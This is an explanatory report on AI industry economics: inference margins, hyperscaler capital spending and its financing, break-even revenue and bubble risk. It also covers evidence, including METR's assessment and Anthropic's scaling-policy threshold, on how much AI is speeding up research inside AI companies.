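The cost of the hardware also suggests that prices are well above the cost of serving. A calculation in *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* considers a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token:

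- Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, so reading a million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- A modern chip can do 10¹⁶ operations a second. At 60% of that speed, it needs about 333 seconds.
- The chip costs about $4.30 an hour, so the million tokens cost about $0.40.

Anthropic charged $5 for a million input tokens on Claude Opus 4.7. The true cost of processing them could be several times higher than calculated, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how large its models are and the calculation assumes very low-precision arithmetic. Output tokens cost more to produce than input tokens cost to process, though Anthropic also charges more for them. The research company SemiAnalysis estimates a gross margin of more than 70% on Opus 4.7, which is within the range implied by Anthropic's accounts.

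Some sales could still be subsidised. Subscriptions made up 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a programmer who runs agents all day on a $200 monthly plan may well cost more than $200 to serve. Light users' fees cover some of that cost. Start-ups that resell Claude at a loss are also spending investors' money on it, and Anthropic's accounts wouldn't show how much.

The sceptics have a much better case against OpenAI, at least for 2025. Its revenue of $13.1 billion was about $10.7 billion less than it spent on running models and on research, before counting marketing and Microsoft's share. It would have had to raise prices by about 80%, without losing any customers, to close that gap through prices alone. But serving paying users cost only about $4.5 billion, roughly a third of what they paid. Investors were funding free users and the development of new models,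 and OpenAI could cut spending on either, at the risk of losing future customers to its rivals.

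## How expected returns turn into computing power

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan combined capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, more than five times what customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic in a year at current rates. Most of the money goes to chips and data centres for AI. Spending this much makes sense only if AI sales keep growing for years.

### Why investment runs ahead of revenue

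Suppose a cloud company needs $2 of chips for every $1 of yearly AI sales, and the chips last five years. It sells $10 billion of AI services a year, so it owns $20 billion of chips. If it expects the same sales next year, it only has to replace a fifth of its chips, for $4 billion. If it expects sales of $30 billion, it also has to buy another $40 billion of chips, for a total of $44 billion. The higher forecast makes its investment eleven times larger, even though its current revenue is the same.

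Revenue still affects investment, mainly by changing expectations. An investor who doubted the demand for AI would probably raise their forecast after seeing OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than triple in eight months. Revenue also supplies cash, although the biggest spenders get most of theirs from advertising, shopping and older software, and it can serve as collateral. A developer with a 15-year lease signed by Microsoft can borrow much of the cost of a data centre because the lender is relying on Microsoft to pay the rent, but a customer who can cancel next month is little help in getting a loan.

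Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a formal model of this link and the rest of the investment loop. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more of the tasks that people do now, and the extra output funds more investment.

If a dollar buys H units of computing power and software efficiency is S, it buys H × S units of effective compute. When the world invests I dollars in a year and loses a share δ of its computing power Q as chips wear out, Q changes by I × H − δQ. Buying quickly costs more because chip factories take time to expand. For ordinary capital, which the model treats in much the same way, adding I to a stock K costs I + aI²/2K. If a is 1, for example, adding 10 to a stock of 100 costs 10.5, but adding 100 costs 150.

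An imaginary planner makes all investment decisions to maximise the value of people's consumption now and in the future. AI's current revenue does not affect these decisions. In the basic version of the model, the planner knows exactly how much computing power is needed to automate any given share of work.

Epoch AI reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output. Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical review by economists, highlights the default scenario's forecast of 23% growth in world GDP in 2027. These results may mean that the world is investing far too little in AI, but they are certainly due in part to advantages the model's planner has over real investors. The planner counts benefits to everyone, while a company counts only the profit it can keep, and the model leaves out competition between AI companies.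 The planner is also certain that AI will eventually be able to do all work.

In an optional version of GATE, the planner lacks that certainty and considers several possible curves relating computing power to automation. The curves are identical up to a point, after which all but one level off. Until AI reaches that point, the planner can't tell which curve is true, and so tends to invest less, or later. Real investors have the same problem, because they would have seen steady progress so far on any of the curves.

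Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backwards from investment to what firms believe. A firm should add capital until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return its investors require. If it wants far more capital and those costs haven't changed, it must expect the capital to be more productive. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the spending projected through 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises 2.7-fold, which by itself would add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. The estimate is of what executives believe, and it holds only if they invest to maximise profit. A company that fears losing to a rival might spend just as much while expecting a poor return.

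### What the companies are spending

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from company filings that Wachter and Wachter compiled. The 2026 figures are the companies' guidance in October, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Capital expenditure ($ billion) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
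| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Total | 219 | 360 | 720–740 |

The totals are approximate, because Microsoft's first two figures are for years ending in June and the companies count leased equipment differently. Some of the spending is also unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending in the third quarter, and the rest includes warehouses.

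With Oracle included, Wachter and Wachter put the 2026 total at 2.4% of US GDP, up from 0.8% in 2024. The telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's share, since the companies also build abroad. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) cites an estimate of $10.3 trillion through 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, which would exceed the booms that built America's railroads, highways and electric grid. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

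They have already promised much of the money. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, about four and a half times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. It had another $152 billion in leases yet to begin and other obligations. EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* put Meta's future commitments in the summer at close to $700 billion, including $279 billion for data centre leases.

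The AI companies have also committed to buying computing power. Anthropic's commitments come to roughly $800 billion, and Amazon expects Anthropic to use 5 gigawatts of its Trainium chips and OpenAI to use 2. Adding all these commitments together would count some computing power twice, because a cloud company may have promised to buy chips to supply what Anthropic has promised to rent.

### Where the money comes from

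Hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centres on this scale, used to pay for nearly all of them with cash from their existing businesses. Their capital expenditure now uses up most of that cash. Fitzgerald calculates that free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was $62 billion at the four companies over the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had projected in June that capital expenditure at the four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in that quarter.

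The companies can sell shares to make up the difference. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion this way and that Meta is considering $95 billion. Companies can also borrow. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, forecasts that debt will pay for a growing part of the investment and that private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) will become much more important.

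Often another company pays for the building. Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, summarising work by the Columbia finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, describes a shift towards landlords and special-purpose vehicles, companies set up to own particular assets. Meta, for example, has agreed to provide 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will start renting in 2028 and 2029. This saves Meta about $33 billion in construction costs, but it will owe the rent whether or not its AI makes money.

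Debt makes delays more dangerous. If AI profits arrive three years late, shareholders earn less than they expected, but a borrower that depends on those profits may miss its payments and have to sell its data centres. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin considers the risks to financial stability moderate so far, and notes that share prices have risen far above what debt markets imply about the same companies.

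Suppliers also finance their customers. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic have received large sums from the hyperscalers and from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, but it has in effect exchanged chips for shares, and no user of AI has paid anything yet.

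### Working out the break-even

In 2024, the venture capital firm Sequoia popularised calculations of how much AI has to earn with its "$600 billion question", which *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) revisits. Sequoia's David Cahn started with Nvidia sales of $150 billion a year. He doubled this to include other data centre costs, such as buildings and power, and doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin. The result was $600 billion a year, far more than AI was earning.

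A calculation for 2026 can start with the yearly cost of owning the equipment. If equipment costs P and lasts L years, it loses P/L in value each year. Its average value is P/2, so investors who require a return of r need another rP/2 a year. At a 10% return, $730 billion of equipment that lasts five years costs $146 billion a year in depreciation and about $37 billion a year in returns to investors.

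But buildings last longer than chips. About 65% of Alphabet's recent infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres, which the company estimates will last seven to 40 years. The last two rows of this table use that split for all four companies and an assumed life of 20 years for data centres.

| How long the $730 billion of assets last | Depreciation ($ billion a year) | Return to investors ($ billion a year) | Total ($ billion a year) |
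|---|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts 5 years | 146.0 | 36.5 | 182.5 |
| Everything lasts 3 years | 243.3 | 36.5 | 279.8 |
| Equipment lasts 5 years, data centres 20 | 107.7 | 36.5 | 144.2 |
| Equipment lasts 3 years, data centres 20 | 170.9 | 36.5 | 207.4 |

That is only the cost of one year's purchases. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) estimate that six companies (the four above plus Oracle and SpaceX) have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024. Excluding electricity and staff, the yearly cost is a quarter of the purchase price, or $300 billion, if everything lasts five years, and about $460 billion if everything lasts three.

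Revenue is harder to add up because the same dollar can appear twice. When a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $50 of it for computing power, the two companies together report $150 in revenue. Bernstein and Cummings's figures imply that the six hyperscalers will earn about $180 billion from AI this year. Customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic about $131 billion a year, for a total of $311 billion. But Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing power at its third-quarter rate, and both figures probably include most of that. Counting it once leaves about $270 billion, and removing OpenAI's payments to cloud companies would lower the total further.

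So customers are paying less than the equipment costs, even if it lasts five years. Much of the equipment bought in 2026 is meant for customers in 2027 and later, so this shortfall is less worrying than it would be in a mature industry. Bernstein and Cummings think the hyperscalers need $520 billion to $850 billion in AI revenue over the next year, three to four and a half times what they earned this year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue recently grew by 25% in three months, which would multiply it by about 2.4 over a year. Growth at that pace would miss even the low end of the target, but not hopelessly.

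Estimates for 2030 are more daunting. Bernstein and Cummings report that several analysts independently concluded that AI companies will need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion in additional revenue a year by then, five or six times the current amount. That multiple implies that AI already earns about $500 billion a year, far more than the $180 billion in their own September figures, so the analysts agree more closely on the revenue AI needs than on its current revenue. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that annual revenue will fall $800 billion short in 2030. All these targets depend on future spending. If sales disappoint in 2027, the companies can buy less in 2028 and would then need less revenue to break even.

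### Is it a bubble?

Bernstein and Cummings say yes, although Cummings told Peck that he expects AI to eventually make trillions of dollars in profit. He objects to the timing, because the chips may be obsolete before the profits arrive.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how long chips stay valuable. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* used rental prices to estimate what a chip earns as it ages. Returns are substantial for three years, but in the fourth the rent no longer covers the full cost of owning and running the chip. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so a $60,000 server adds $10,000 a year to its recorded costs. Spreading the cost over three years would add $20,000 a year and lower current reported profits. Research Affiliates acknowledges that rental prices are an imperfect guide to a chip's life. Customers will pay well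 for old chips while computing power is scarce, and an oversupply would make those chips lose value sooner.

The objection about circular deals is weaker than it was in 2025, at least for Anthropic, whose revenue now more than covers its bill for computing power. But if an AI company failed, the hyperscalers that invested in it would still lose both a customer and the value of their shares.

Some equipment may also sit idle for lack of electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. A six-month wait wastes 10% of a chip's life if it lasts five years and 17% if it lasts three. *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (Bazilian, 2026) lists connecting data centres to power among the things the industry hasn't yet proved it can do. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion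 in October because other companies were late delivering capacity, which suggests construction delays continue.

Even busy data centres can be bad investments. In a Fortune article (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus compares the hyperscalers to airlines, which provide a valuable service but have high costs and compete away most of their profits.

The best reply to all this is that the companies can't build fast enough. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion. Google says it can't meet demand for its data centres, and S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found the same shortage across the large cloud companies in March. A shortage doesn't prove that prices are high enough, because underpriced products also sell out. But Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), at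 SemiAnalysis, found that sales of Claude through Amazon helped raise the operating margin of Amazon's cloud business by about two percentage points in one quarter, which suggests that Amazon isn't selling computing power at a loss.

The hyperscalers can also cite long contracts with their customers, but these are only as reliable as the customers' ability to pay. Anthropic is one of those customers, and many of its own customers can leave at short notice. If they did, Anthropic couldn't pay the hyperscalers, even though the hyperscalers would have a strong legal claim to the money.

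Defenders of the boom often cite railways and telecoms networks, which stayed useful after many of their original investors lost money. Dubach uses the same history to warn that useful infrastructure can still ruin its investors. The analogy is also weaker for AI, because fibre-optic cable laid in 1999 could still carry traffic twenty years later, whereas a chip bought in 2026 will be far behind newer ones by the early 2030s. The buildings and power connections will last, but they account for only about a third of Alphabet's infrastructure spending.

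### What the money has bought

By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that many companies used to train models in 2023 and 2024. Running this hardware takes more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy the H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the data end before Nvidia recorded any sales of its Rubin chips. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Colossus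 1 took the record with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.

Most of the growth in computing capacity has come from higher spending. Capital expenditure at the five companies that Wachter and Wachter track rose by 69% in 2025, and they project that it will nearly double in 2026. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, each dollar buys only about 25% to 50% more capacity each year. The comparison is rough because the spending includes buildings and the capacity figures cover buyers worldwide. Higher prices can also use up part of a larger budget. Amazon cited the rising cost of memory when it raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion.

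### If the money dried up

In October, *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them* (Hoffman, 2026) predicted that shareholders would have to end the boom. Three weeks later, the four companies lost a combined $900 billion in market value in a day after reporting their results. Alphabet fell 13%, partly because growth in its search business had slowed. Shareholders can't easily order a company to stop building, particularly at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, but they can make building more expensive to finance. After a 13% fall, Alphabet has to issue about 15% more shares to raise the same $85 billion.

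A funding cut would slow the growth of computing power well before it reduced the amount in use. Suppose chips last five years, and companies have just added 100 units of computing power after years of increasing their additions 2.5-fold annually. They then own about 165 units, most of them less than a year old. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, the total changes as follows.

| Spending on chips from now on | Growth in total computing power, first year | Second year |
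|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising, so additions still grow 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Stays at this year's level | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Halves and stays there | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Stops completely | about 2% lower | about 4% lower |

Growth would therefore slow sharply even if spending only stopped rising. Purchase commitments would delay the slowdown, since Alphabet can't quickly cancel its $924 billion of commitments, and most data centres already under construction would still open.

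A crash could make computing power cheaper for a while. If a company that owns chips went bankrupt, its creditors would rather rent them out for anything above the cost of running them than leave them switched off. AI companies with cash could then train larger models than they had planned. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to take advantage of this, though, because some of their largest investors are the companies that would be cutting back, and Anthropic would still owe the prices it agreed to during the boom.

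## How much AI speeds up research inside AI companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast that month as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. METR's researchers had unusually deep access to the company's data, but they are quite unsure of the number, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The figures that AI companies publish themselves are easier to check, but most of them measure how much the models are used, which can be a poor guide to how much the models have improved.

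### Code and agent hours

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before that. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share of the code, because Anthropic can't trace everything Claude writes and counts some automatically generated files as not Claude's. But the share doesn't measure speed, since an engineer who dictated every line to Claude would raise it to 100% and might finish no sooner. The eightfold increase is better evidence of a speedup, though Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Among the GitHub developers that Demirer and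 colleagues tracked, lines of code rose 17-fold while releases rose by only 30%.

Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned an engineer to this for four years, so the fixes were useful but didn't save four years of work.

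OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. The Rundown AI notes that these list prices don't show what OpenAI spends to run the agents. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure.

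The 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday that Friar quotes come from the same data. They amount to about 25 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. The figure measures effort rather than progress, but it helps date the change, because until June 2026 OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked.

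The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research results than the amount of code or agent hours. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI's researchers may already have had more experiments ready than they could run. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Chips assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers seem to have had plenty of other uses for the chips, so an agent that prepares experiments faster may mostly add to the number waiting to run. It would help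 more by picking better experiments or reducing the compute each one needs.

### Which parts of research the agents do

Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into six phases, and OpenAI used this list to classify what its agents produce.

| Phase | What it includes | What the companies report |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | People set priorities, and agents do very little high-level planning |
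| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Claude can often find a method once a person has set the goal |
| Build | Code and datasets | Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code, and code was the main output of OpenAI's agents in January 2026 |
| Run | Training, evaluation, hardware and serving | OpenAI's agents do much more monitoring of runs than in January |
| Analyse | Experiments, models and outside work | Agent use has grown at OpenAI |
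| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Agent use has grown at OpenAI |

Agents also troubleshoot research infrastructure. Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests for help in one of the main support channels, and a team that held office hours for stuck colleagues ended them because so few people came.

Planning accounts for a tiny share of agent output, but it would account for little even if agents did all the planning, because choosing between two research directions takes a paragraph and pursuing one takes thousands of lines of code. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue is better evidence of who does the planning.

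Humans also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention might take a minute, so the agent could still have saved most of a day, but somebody had to monitor it. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

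Anthropic tried to measure Claude's research judgement on real work. It found 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a detour, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

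Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong in one decision in ten, Claude's suggestion would be better about a quarter of the time. That could still help a researcher who can recognise the better suggestions.

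A common objection is that choosing what to work on matters more than everything the agents do. Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks agents can't speed up research at all. It's a weaker reason to expect ever-larger gains, because Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff have many more ideas than they can pursue.

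### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic finds large gains plausible but thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research has shown that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

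Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly how the question was worded and how long respondents spent answering it. The wording matters a lot because a hurried respondent might give the speedup on coding alone, which is larger than the gain in total output.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company had used to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey was little evidence for it, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The same kinds of problems apply to surveys that report large speedups.

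By October, staff were reporting larger gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees used emoji to estimate how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The March figure was a median and this one is an average, so comparing them doesn't show that the speedup has tripled. If nine people answer 4 and one answers 84, the median is 4 and the average is 12.

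### From code to research uplift

METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate research uplift from the amount of code researchers produce rather than from their own reports of their productivity. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is C^β × N^(1−β), where C is code, N is everything else the researcher produces, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If coding took half the time, and C has grown eightfold while N hasn't changed, then output has grown by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

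Somewhat surprisingly, this answer barely depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), researchers would spend less time coding, so coding would have to be about 23 times faster to explain the eightfold increase, and the freed time would make them 2.75 times as productive. If it is a very good substitute (an elasticity of 3), they would spend nearly all their time coding, so a 4.2-fold speedup would explain the increase, and they would be 3.07 times as productive.

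The model's results become extreme at low elasticities. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for a similar quantity on GitHub. Even at 0.3, the model implies that coding at Anthropic is more than 100 times faster and that researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity must be higher. Much of the extra code may instead have little value, in which case the model's starting point is wrong.

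Kwa takes that possibility seriously. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for this would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Researchers also build things they don't need, partly because building has become fun. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

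Progress would speed up less than researchers do, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of progress rises with researcher uplift to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. This table applies the simple model and Greenblatt's rule to Anthropic's code output.

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to the old level | Implied research uplift | Implied pace of progress |
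|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| April–June 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

All of these numbers are too high if much of the code is padding. They also depend on a chain of assumptions and don't measure whether the models got better.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

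METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

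A year of research at 1.9 times the old pace produces 23 months' worth of progress. A year at 1.4 times the old pace produces 17 months' worth, and a year at 1.1 times produces 13, a gain that would be hard to notice.

METR offers two explanations for why its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, much of the apparent acceleration comes from comparing Anthropic's recent progress with a slow period in its own history.

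The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR couldn't publish, and the team wasn't unanimous. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, the kind benchmarks can grade. Progress on open-ended work could have sped up less.

### Estimating a change in slope

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes mostly from how the index works. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to Anthropic's method, explains that the company combines results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks using item response theory, a technique from educational testing. The technique assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the results, so a model gets a score even if it hasn't taken every test.

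The results can show that model C is better than model B and that B is better than model A, but whether C's lead over B is bigger than B's lead over A depends partly on how one assumes difficulty is spread across the tasks. Stretching the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster, and compressing it makes progress look slower. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data provide little reason to prefer 1.9 to, say, 1.5. Newer models also get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, leaving fewer questions to distinguish them.

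Once the scores are fixed, the analyst fits two straight lines that meet at a break date and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The choice of date can greatly affect this ratio. For example, a hypothetical company releases a model every six months, with scores of 100, 107, 114, 121, 135 and 142. Each new model scores 7 points higher than the last, except for one that scores 14 points higher.

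| How the analyst fits the scores | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines that meet at the fourth model | 14.7 | 21.4 | 1.5 |
| Two lines that meet at the fifth model | 16.8 | 19.6 | 1.2 |
| Two lines with a jump between the fourth and fifth models | 14.0 | 14.0 | 1.0 |

All three analysts use the same six scores, and one finds no acceleration. The next model's score would help settle the matter. It should be 149 if there was only a single jump, or about 154 if the first fit is right.

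Anthropic's actual record raises the same question, because Mythos Preview was a big improvement on the Opus models before it. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a case for a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models that METR added make that case hard to maintain, since they kept improving at the faster rate. METR dated these models by when most employees got access.

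In *dprkay's Shortform*, the online commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways with Claude's help. dprkay found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the slope changes ten weeks later. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from these choices, so it understates the full margin of error.

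### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's training computing power didn't start growing faster. Its steady growth still made the models better, but can't easily explain why their rate of improvement changed.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace doubled and the contributions are additive, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old level, or to about 1.3 times using the 1.4 estimate. Anthropic's researchers disagree about AI's share.

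METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The code figures support this view. They imply that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by only about 1.3 in the last quarter of 2025, and the models released that quarter had been in development for some time, when the tools were worse.

The best rival explanation is a change in training methods. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous blogger, responded to METR's report by pointing out that the pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later, and each company has sped up once.

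This fits METR's view of late 2025 quite well. It fits 2026 less well if METR is right about the 80%, but little of the evidence for that is public. The two explanations make different predictions. If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's progress should continue along its new, steeper line. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper, and OpenAI's should steepen a second time, because its agents didn't start working more hours than its researchers until the summer of 2026. Epoch AI has a suitable set of tests, which compare a straight line and a line with one break against curves that keep accelerating.

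Hiring may also have contributed to the speedup. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI factor that is redacted in the published report. A third said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

METR doesn't think AI can yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't assess this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

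### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The difference between 1.8 and 2 matters because Anthropic has built a threshold around a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it meets two conditions:

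- The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In April 2026, Anthropic said it was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. In August it reported a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By early November, its prospectus said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

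Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The main argument against this is that METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, may have been slow for Anthropic. The policy calls for the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, and a faster baseline would put the ratio of recent progress to the baseline below two. The argument in favour is that the policy also counts progress the company expects, so Anthropic could meet the first condition before the benchmark scores show a doubling.

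METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were already past its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Brinsa reports that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two and said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally consistent with these figures, but a reader would probably have imagined a much lower number.

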